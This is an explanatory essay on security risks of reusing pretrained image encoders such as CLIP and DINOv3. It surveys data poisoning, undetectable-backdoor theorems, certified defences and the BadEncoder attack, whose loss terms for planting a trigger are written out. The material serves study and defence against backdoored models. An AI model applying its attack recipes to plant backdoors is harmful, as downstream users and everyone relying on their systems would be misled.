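# Security Risks of Reusing Pretrained Encoders Whose Training Data Cannot Be Inspected

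## How pretrained encoders are reused and what their users must trust

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to inputs with similar content, so later programs can work with embeddings instead of the raw input. Companies and research groups train encoders on hundreds of millions or billions of items, mostly from the web, and release the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Many other people build on those weights without having seen the training data. If somebody has planted a fault in the weights, it can pass into everything built on them.

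A small firm that wants software to read traffic signs from a car's camera might have a few thousand labelled photographs and one graphics card. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders for images and text. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web, and the largest transformer-based version took 12 days on 256 processors. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that they used up to 2,048 of Google's TPU chips to train a newer family of encoders from Google DeepMind. The firm can't train at this scale, so it downloads an encoder, runs its photographs through it, and trains a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. It builds the classifier itself but relies on someone else's encoder to turn pixels into embeddings.

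### How contrastive learning makes an encoder

These encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, which uses a task derived from the data itself instead of human labels. In contrastive learning, the task is matching, so training pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes others apart.

The simplest version to follow is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, built from a few standard parts. Training takes a batch of $N$ unlabelled images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns each view into an embedding $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into another vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss (the quantity that training tries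 to make small) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and $k$ runs over every view in the batch except $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The network has to pick which of the other views came from the same picture as view $i$, and the fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct one.

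In a batch of two images, each view has one true partner and two wrong candidates. An untrained network that assigns all three the same similarity gives the partner a probability of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.10. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.9 and leaves the others at 0.1, with $\tau = 0.5$, the probability rises to about 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Real batches are much harder. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images, which gives each view 16,382 wrong candidates. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder $f$.

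This procedure does not refer to stop signs or any other category. The network learns whatever features solve the matching task, including ones nobody intended. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of the same picture tend to share its colours, and they suspect that a network trained with cropping alone matches colours instead of content. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut and made the embeddings much better. An attacker can exploit the same tendency by planting a pattern that reliably predicts the match, because training favours learning that pattern too.

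CLIP replaces the two views with an image and its caption. An image encoder and a text encoder produce embeddings in a shared space, and training compares every image in the batch with every caption. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}\right]$$

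The first term rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contains 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion incorrect ones. The caption in effect serves as a label, so anyone who can post a captioned picture on the web can write a label.

Newer encoders are trained differently. SigLIP 2 learns to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, and also trains on captioning and on images alone. Meta's DINOv3 trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output, without using captions. These changes affect quality considerably, but users depend just as much on data collected by someone else.

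### Forms of reuse

The traffic-sign firm would probably start with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of an unchanged encoder. For each class $c$, the probe learns a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and it assigns an image $x$ to the class with the largest $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$. Radford and colleagues reached 92.5% accuracy this way on a standard set of German traffic signs, using a large CLIP encoder. People also use linear probes in security work. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares them on 24 frozen encoders for detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system, for instance with a printed photograph.

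If the firm had no labelled photographs, it could use zero-shot classification. It would write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder would embed each sentence. Each new image would then get the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's own. This method needs an encoder trained on images and text together, and its accuracy varies between tasks. The same CLIP encoder reached only 50.3% accuracy on the German signs. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand everyday categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching an older network trained on all 1.28 million of ImageNet's labelled images.

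Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the encoder's weights on the user's data. It needs few labels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a SimCLR encoder on 1% of ImageNet's labels, and the correct class was among its top five predictions 85.8% of the time. The new task can also differ greatly from the original training data. *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests DINOv3, which was trained on public Instagram posts, on medical ultrasound, using both probing and fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning changes the encoder, it might weaken something harmful hidden in it, whereas probing leaves the encoder unchanged.

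Some systems compare embeddings directly, without a classifier. In image search, for example, the system embeds the query and returns the stored items whose embeddings are closest to it. Robotics and manufacturing can use the same method. *Back to the Feature* (2026) describes an earlier system, CNOS, that finds an object in a scene by comparing parts of the picture with stored views of the object, using embeddings from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The paper's own pose-estimation method has DINOv3 as its only learned component, so it has no other trained part that might correct a bad embedding.

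The last common use is as the visual part of a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. A small connector network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built 210 such systems by pairing 70 encoder configurations with three language models. They first trained the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. In a system built this way, the language model receives information about the image only through the encoder's output.

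SigLIP 2 encoders were among the best in that comparison, and they are used in unrelated products. The models in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) that accept images all use one, and so does *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a model for European Portuguese. The two teams chose different variants from the same provider. SigLIP 2 was trained on WebLI, a Google dataset of 10 billion images with text in 109 languages. DINOv3's training set holds 1.689 billion images drawn from about 17 billion public Instagram images, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), itself an example of reuse in medicine.

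The original CLIP is also still popular. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page with OpenAI's *Model Card* for one version shows 6,420,782 downloads in a month, while a listing on the site gives 28.8 million for the same model. Such counts vary widely, and one automated system can download a file many times, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. They are still large for a model that OpenAI presented as a research output. The listing also includes CLIP-type models for fashion (2.44 million downloads) and biomedicine (831,000).

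A pretrained model can also be modified and republished several times before a user downloads it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads of all kinds of models on Hugging Face and found that 7% went to models that had been through at least two rounds of modification. Anyone who downloads such a model depends on its original developer and everyone who modified it.

### What an attack does, and how researchers measure it

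In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change what a model learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 300 images in a set of 3 million is a rate of 0.01%.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a classifier of American traffic signs. The classifier worked normally on unmarked signs but reported a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights directly, and the poisoning rate may not apply when the weights are changed directly.

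An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a weakness in the network and can choose a trigger that is convenient to use and unlikely to draw attention, such as a sticker. Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are small alterations to an input, computed to fool an honestly trained network by exploiting a weakness it already has.

Targeted poisoning is narrower. The attacker wants one particular input to get one particular wrong label, say a single photograph of a single junction, and everything else to stay normal. The photograph needs no trigger. Untargeted poisoning does general damage and lowers accuracy across the board. (Gu and colleagues also use "untargeted" for a backdoor that makes triggered inputs come out wrong without fixing which wrong answer they get. That is still a backdoor, since ordinary inputs are unaffected.)

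Two numbers describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. Suppose a tester pastes the trigger onto 1,000 photographs of signs that aren't speed limits. If the firm's classifier labels 950 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate is 95%. This rate needs a baseline, because the trigger can also confuse a classifier without a backdoor. If a classifier built on a clean encoder makes the same mistake on 10 of the 1,000 photographs, nearly all of the effect comes from the backdoor, but if it makes the mistake on 600, much less of the effect does.

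Targeted poisoning has only one input to test, so its success rate is measured across training runs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified the chosen image. A 40% success rate here means that the attack worked in 40% of the training runs, not that 40% of images were misclassified.

### Three attacker positions

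A dishonest provider has the most power because it chooses the data, loss and training schedule, and can edit the weights afterwards. Its only real constraint is that the encoder must look good enough for people to want it.

A republisher takes someone else's clean encoder, alters it and uploads the result as though it were the original or an improvement on it. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) consider both this attacker and the dishonest provider in *BadEncoder*. The republisher may lack the original training data but can collect other images and modify the finished weights. Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker never sees the user's labelled data and can't interfere with the user's training. Even so, a traffic-sign classifier built on one of their altered encoders assigned images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 99% of the time.

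Republishing models is common and mostly useful, but it makes a harmful copy somewhat harder to notice. For example, the Xenova account's *clip-vit-large-patch14* page on Hugging Face offers CLIP converted to another file format, and had 8,950 downloads in a month. There is nothing wrong with this copy, but people who regularly download converted or mirrored models have little reason to be suspicious of another unfamiliar account name.

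The web contributor puts pictures, or pictures with captions, where a provider's scraper will collect them, but has no control over the rest of the data, the encoder's training or what users build later. Carlini and Terzis point out that the poisoning rates in earlier attacks on supervised classifiers would require controlling about a million images in CLIP's dataset, which they call unrealistic. They study attackers who control 100 to 10,000 times fewer. The contributor is the weakest of the three attackers, but the only one that the provider's honesty does nothing to stop. Carlini and Terzis note that scraped data reaches the learning algorithm without any human review, so a provider acting in good faith can still release a backdoored encoder.

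### What the user can and cannot check

The firm can check the file it downloads against a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes. Hugging Face's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* comes with a download tool that computes the hash and compares it with an expected value. A match shows that the firm has the same file as whoever recorded that value. This is a good defence against a republisher who alters the file, but only if the value comes from the original provider, because a republisher can also publish a correct hash of the altered file. It does nothing against a dishonest provider or a web contributor, because the fault was there before anyone computed the hash. A digital signature, which ties a file to its publisher, has the same limit.

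The firm can and should also read the code that loads and runs the model, but this kind of backdoor is in the weights. The CLIP encoders in that file contain about 400 million numbers, and no one can tell by reading them how the network will respond to a yellow sticker.

Users usually cannot inspect the training data. OpenAI states in CLIP's model card that it "will not be releasing the dataset". Even if a dataset of that size were public, one person viewing an image per second without stopping would need more than twelve years to see all 400 million images. The firm can read the provider's description of the training procedure, but it could confirm that description only by repeating the training, and a firm that could afford to do so would not need to download the encoder.

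The remaining check is accuracy on test data, which nearly everyone measures. In Gu and colleagues' definition of the problem, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out data reaches some threshold, so the attacker builds a backdoored model that reaches it. In their traffic-sign experiment, the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point. Jia and colleagues report a loss within 1% in most cases, and Carlini and Terzis found no statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy. The firm has no clean version of its encoder to compare with, so it would not notice a difference of that size.

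A little probability shows how weak the check is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an encoder has a backdoor, once it has passed the test, are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{clean})}$$

If 99% of clean encoders and 98% of backdoored ones pass the test, the backdoored pass rate divided by the clean one is about 0.99. A pass therefore lowers the odds that the encoder is backdoored only from 1:1,000 to about 0.99:1,000. Testing on more ordinary photographs won't help, because none of them contains the trigger, and the firm doesn't know what the trigger is. The test does catch untargeted poisoning and clumsy backdoors that spoil ordinary performance, but a competent attacker makes sure the encoder passes.

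A firm that reuses an encoder has to trust more people than one that trains its own. A firm that labels its own pictures and trains its own network has to trust its staff and its data suppliers. Once it downloads an encoder, it also has to trust the provider's honesty and handling of scraped data, and every party that handled the file in between. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual situation, because the cost of training pushes most users towards third-party encoders of uncertain provenance. The provider may not have offered any assurance that the encoder is suitable for use in a product. OpenAI's model card, for example, puts every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, out of scope.

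Attackers benefit from the scale of reuse just as users do, because one planted fault can reach every system built on the encoder, including systems that didn't exist when the attacker planted it. This can happen even if the developers of those systems make no mistakes. Tschannen and colleagues designed SigLIP 2 so that users of the older SigLIP can "simply swap out" the weights, but users could swap in a compromised file just as easily.

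A backdoored encoder won't do the same harm in every system, though. Jia and colleagues' attacker chooses particular tasks and classes in advance. If a backdoor pulls images towards "speed limit", its effect is hard to predict in an ultrasound system, which has no such class. Gu and colleagues tested a smaller change of task when they retrained their backdoored American sign classifier to read Swedish signs. Although the new classifier had a different set of signs to tell apart, the trigger still reduced accuracy on signs that carried it by 25% on average.

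## What has been proved about planting and finding backdoors

Besides testing accuracy, a user could try altered inputs to search for a trigger, or run statistical tests on the weights. Cryptographers and learning theorists have studied whether any such method is guaranteed to find a backdoor. Their answers depend on what the attacker controls, what the user can see and what the user can assume about the data.

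Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave a precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. They compare two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier $h$. The attacker's returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly alter any input so that $\tilde{h}$ changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ behaves almost identically on the two:

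$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it flags a model as suspicious, $n$ is the problem size, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A model that passes such a test is therefore about as likely to have a backdoor as it was before the test.

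### Users who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier when users can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, as with an online service. The attack uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

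Nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one input isn't valid for another.

A firm that downloads an encoder can read the weights, and the construction isn't designed to hide the checker in them, so the firm might notice that something is there. It still couldn't work out a triggered input, so trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that behaves like a trigger, would fail against this design. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classification and found that checking the signatures added considerable overhead.

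The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has published a proof that they do, and such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports rumours of unpublished AI results on that problem, but rumours aren't a reason to drop the assumption. OpenAI has refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes attacks that build on this refutation as only slightly subexponential, whereas an attack would have to run in polynomial time to undermine the theorem.

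### Users who can read the weights

The second result in the 2022 paper is closer to the position of someone who downloads an encoder. The user sees every weight and even the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. It covers far fewer models, though. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer of random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

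The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. This is a small version of encoder reuse, with the cosines as the frozen encoder and the $w_i$ as a linear probe.

The attacker runs the unmodified algorithm on unmodified data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker draws the $g_i$ so that adding a secret vector $k$ to the input shifts the quantity in each inner bracket by roughly a half. A cosine shifted by half a period changes sign, so every feature flips, and so does the sum, whatever the values of the $w_i$. A user who trains the probe carefully on clean data therefore still gets a backdoored classifier. The trigger is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

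A user would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) to detect the tampering. CLWE is the problem of telling truly random vectors from ones with a faint hidden periodic pattern. It is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Researchers assume these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

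In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks lattices with extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that cryptographers use structured lattices because they make implementations more efficient, and that the attack exploits this structure. CIRG notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. The 2022 theorem relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands.

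Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its security rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a random acquaintance network of $n$ people in which someone has secretly picked $k$ and made them all acquainted with each other. The task is to find this group. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. The conjecture gives a weaker guarantee than cryptographers usually want, because exhaustive search over small groups takes only about $n^{\log n}$ steps, much less than exponential time.

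Real encoders have many layers, and training changes all of them. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that the 2022 proof needs the clean weights to follow a known random distribution that the attacker can imitate. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pretrained encoder.

Another weakness of the 2022 paper is that it never proves the key gives its owner any special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples against the Fourier-feature network than the key provides, so an attacker might not need the backdoor, even though it is undetectable.

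### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a dishonest provider can plant a backdoor in a deep network whose first layer is a frozen random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. The later layers may learn, but they must roughly preserve distances. The provider chooses $A$ together with a secret vector $z$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Then $A(x+z)\approx Ax$, so $x$ and $x+z$ get almost the same embedding. Finding a comparable $z$ from $A$ alone would require solving hard lattice problems.

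The clean and backdoored networks are also statistically close, with a difference of about $\sqrt{m/n}$, so when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which is which. This backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which could produce a false match in an image search, but it doesn't by itself send inputs to a class the attacker has chosen.

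Bogdanov and colleagues tried the design on an embedding model for small greyscale images of clothing, with $n=784$ and $m=256$. A linear classifier on its embeddings reached about 89% accuracy. The theorem guarantees very little at this size. With constants and logarithmic factors left out, the bound on the statistical difference is about 0.57. The key's guaranteed advantage is at most about $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}\approx 0.02$, but it must exceed 1 to show that the owner can do something others can't.

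In separate tests on single layers, the planted vector did hundreds of millions of times better than the best vector that three search algorithms found. But the statistical theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor this strong stays hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests would still miss it, but they leave the proof as an open problem.

Other work gets closer to real models by giving up some of this certainty. Choudhary and colleagues give an argument for pretrained image classifiers based on sparse PCA, the statistical problem behind the 2022 ReLU result. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) applies its construction to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image encoders. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that this construction resists defences is empirical. An earlier method by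 Kalavasis and colleagues covers a broad class of networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code hides how it works. The method is far too slow to use, and it would not apply to an ordinary encoder because even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

### Attackers who only add training data

All these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers. A web contributor can choose neither, and a theorem favours the defender against this weaker attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

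To prove this, let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ carries a trigger and 0 otherwise. If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model whose backdoor fires almost exactly when $V(x)=1$, then that training procedure has learned $V$. A defender with $m$ similar examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy of $V$. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, but with a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

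This would be of limited help to an encoder user, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a user who knows of no trigger has none. Rerunning the attacker's procedure could mean training an encoder from scratch, which is efficient in the mathematical sense but costs far more than the user can pay. The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised to suit its secret. The argument plausibly extends to simple attacks on CLIP, because captions work much like labels, but it does not apply to an encoder trained on images alone, because the training data has no labels.

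Reconstructing a known trigger is also easier than deciding whether a pattern in the data is an attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this decision is impossible without assumptions about the data. Suppose a yellow sticker appears in a few hundred training photographs, always on a speed-limit sign. An attacker may have added those photographs, or some town may really put yellow stickers on its speed-limit signs. Both can produce exactly the same files and therefore the same trained model. A detector given only the files and the model must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

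This argument doesn't rely on cryptography, and more computing power doesn't weaken it. Defenders avoid it by assuming something about attacks, for instance that poisoned examples are outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, roughly the one for which adding a training example with that feature most affects predictions on other examples that share it. Under that assumption, they give a detector with a guarantee. An attacker could respond with a weaker trigger, and natural features can also be strong. Researchers have found an accidental trigger in a public dataset.

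I would not read the argument as saying that users are helpless.

A classifier that reads every sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign is unsafe whether or not an attacker planted that behavior, and its user can fix it without knowing where it came from. The origin matters more to a defender who deletes suspicious data, because deleting a natural feature lowers accuracy.

Manoj and Blum (2021) study such deletion in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They measure a learning problem's vulnerability by its memorisation capacity, roughly how many unusual inputs a model can label arbitrarily while staying correct on normal data. If this capacity is zero, a backdoor can't fit. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, filtering the poisoned examples out of a training set is nearly equivalent to training a model on that set that is both accurate and robust to the trigger.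 An efficient method for either task gives one for the other. Both tasks require the training set, which the encoder's user doesn't have.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if some routine treatment would disable it. The 2022 paper describes one such treatment, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same answer. The averaged model also stays accurate, provided the correct answers vary smoothly between similar inputs. But the user has to guess the size of the trigger, and noise heavy enough to hide a sticker on a sign could also hide the sign itself.

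Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) go further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, with a defense that avoids querying the model directly on the suspicious input $x$. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function $f$, so that $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$ for every $r$. The user picks $r$ at random, queries the model at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracts. In the simplest setting, each query looks completely random, so the trigger in $x$ has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

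This method works even against an undetectable backdoor, because it relies on a property of the correct answers, not of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for functions largely described by a few strong frequency components. Nobody has shown that whether a picture contains a stop sign is such a function of its pixels. It may be a nearly linear function of a good encoder's embedding, but the attacker controls the embedding.

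*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to detect the trigger when it arrives as an input. An attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that its output changes on the trigger, but on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender gets the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger or an ordinary one.

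With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, the defender can succeed for any efficiently learnable kind of function, and for some others. But if secure obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can represent such programs, so no efficient defence would work for every network either. An encoder produced by ordinary training might still be much easier to defend.

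### Certified defences

A certified defence gives a guarantee for an individual prediction, such as "no attacker who added up to 20 training images could have changed this answer". Levine and Feizi (2020) describe a simple way to get one in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split the training data into $k$ separate parts, train a classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. An added image lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result is safe, ties aside, against

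$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added images, because each switched vote narrows the gap by two. A vote of 70 to 20 would survive 24 added images however the attacker designed them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs they managed nine, in a training set of 50,000.

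The traffic-sign firm can't do this for a downloaded encoder, because it doesn't have the pretraining data and couldn't afford to train many encoders. It could split its own labelled photographs and train a hundred probes on the parts, which would protect it against bad labels in those photographs. But all the probes would use the same encoder, so a single fault in the encoder could change every vote. The provider could split the data before pretraining, but each encoder would then learn from only a fraction of it, and users would still have to trust that the provider had split it.

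Certificates against image patches need no training data. PatchGuard, by Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), uses networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image. A sticker can then corrupt only a few features, and the defence masks features with suspiciously large influence. It certifies an image when no patch up to a given size, placed anywhere in it, could change the answer. Most encoders mix information from the whole image, so one sticker can affect every number in the embedding. Jia, Liu and Gong tested PatchGuard against their *BadEncoder* attack and found its protection insufficient. This is consistent with PatchGuard's proof, which covers only the images it certifies.

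### What the theorems leave undecided about trained encoders

The theorems in this section don't establish whether someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in an encoder such as CLIP or DINOv3. The strongest proofs apply only to models with random layers that training never changes, and these encoders aren't built that way. For the same reason, the theorems don't show that a thorough inspection of the weights would find a backdoor.

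Researchers have only partly settled whether backdoors survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent never changes it. A user who tried to fine-tune such an encoder would notice that it learned nothing. They also find that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent without this rebuilding. They leave open whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone reading the weights can also survive gradient descent.

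The theorems also concern the best possible attacker. Someone who plants a simple sticker trigger may leave traces that an ordinary detector finds, and only experiments can measure how often. A provider could in principle avoid the need for detection by proving cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and that producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't protect against the web contributor's poisoned data, because a provider that followed the procedure on that data would pass the check.

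## Experiments in which the attacker alters the encoder

Because the theorems largely don't cover trained encoders, most of what researchers know about attacks on them comes from experiments. In the most direct experiments, researchers act as the dishonest provider or the republisher. They take a working encoder, change its weights, build classifiers on it as a user would, and count how often the trigger works. Jia and colleagues did this in 2021 with BadEncoder, which they present as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning.

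### How BadEncoder changes an encoder

The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$ and chooses a task, a class and a trigger. The attack also needs a collection of unlabelled images and at least one photograph of the chosen class, the reference image, which can come from the web. The attacker makes a copy $f'$ of the encoder and trains it to minimise

$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

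With a single reference image $r$, the three terms are

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of unlabelled images, $x\oplus e$ is image $x$ with the trigger $e$ pasted on, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms. $L_0$ is lowest when every image with the trigger gets the same embedding as the reference image. $L_1$ keeps the reference image's embedding close to its embedding under the clean encoder. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images, so that the altered encoder still works normally.

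Suppose the attacker chooses the class "truck". A user trains a classifier on the altered encoder with clean, correctly labelled photographs. The encoder treats those photographs almost as the original did, so the classifier is much the same as one trained on the original encoder, and it labels the attacker's reference photograph as a truck. Someone then submits a picture of a horse with the trigger in the corner, and the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as the truck photograph. The classifier receives only the embedding, and a linear probe gives nearly equal embeddings nearly equal scores for every class, so it labels the horse as a truck even though the user's training labels were all correct.

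### Attack success on small and large encoders

Jia and colleagues first trained their own small encoders with SimCLR on either CIFAR10 or STL10, two collections of small everyday photographs. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 10 pixels wide on an image 32 pixels wide, which covered about a tenth of the picture. They trained a small neural network on top of each altered encoder for a different dataset.

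In the default test, the encoder was pretrained on CIFAR10 and the classifier sorted STL10 photographs into ten classes, with "truck" as the target. With the backdoored encoder, the classifier labelled 99.73% of images containing the trigger square as trucks (the attack success rate). With a clean encoder, it labelled 10.38% of the same images as trucks, about what one would expect if the square had no effect. Accuracy on ordinary images was 76.18% with the backdoor and 76.14% without it.

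The other five combinations of pretraining data and task gave attack success rates between 95% and just over 99%. In two of these, the task was reading house numbers and the target was the digit one. The trigger explains less of the success in those two cases, because classifiers on clean encoders already labeled 38% and 46% of triggered images as one. This was partly because one is the most common digit in the dataset. In most of the house-number tests, the altered encoders also read ordinary images about ten percentage points more accurately than the clean ones, so a firm choosing an encoder by that accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved the features for this noisy dataset.

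A single encoder can carry several backdoors. When Jia and colleagues planted three triggers for three STL10 classes, each worked more than 99.7% of the time. When they targeted three different tasks instead, the triggers worked 93.35% of the time for traffic signs and 100% for the other two tasks.

Jia and colleagues also tried the attack with 10,000 photographs of food in place of the pretraining images. The attack success rate was still 98.15% on STL10 and 93.27% on traffic signs, though it fell to 84.80% on house numbers. The food photographs have little in common with the images in these tasks, which suggests that almost any varied set of images would work.

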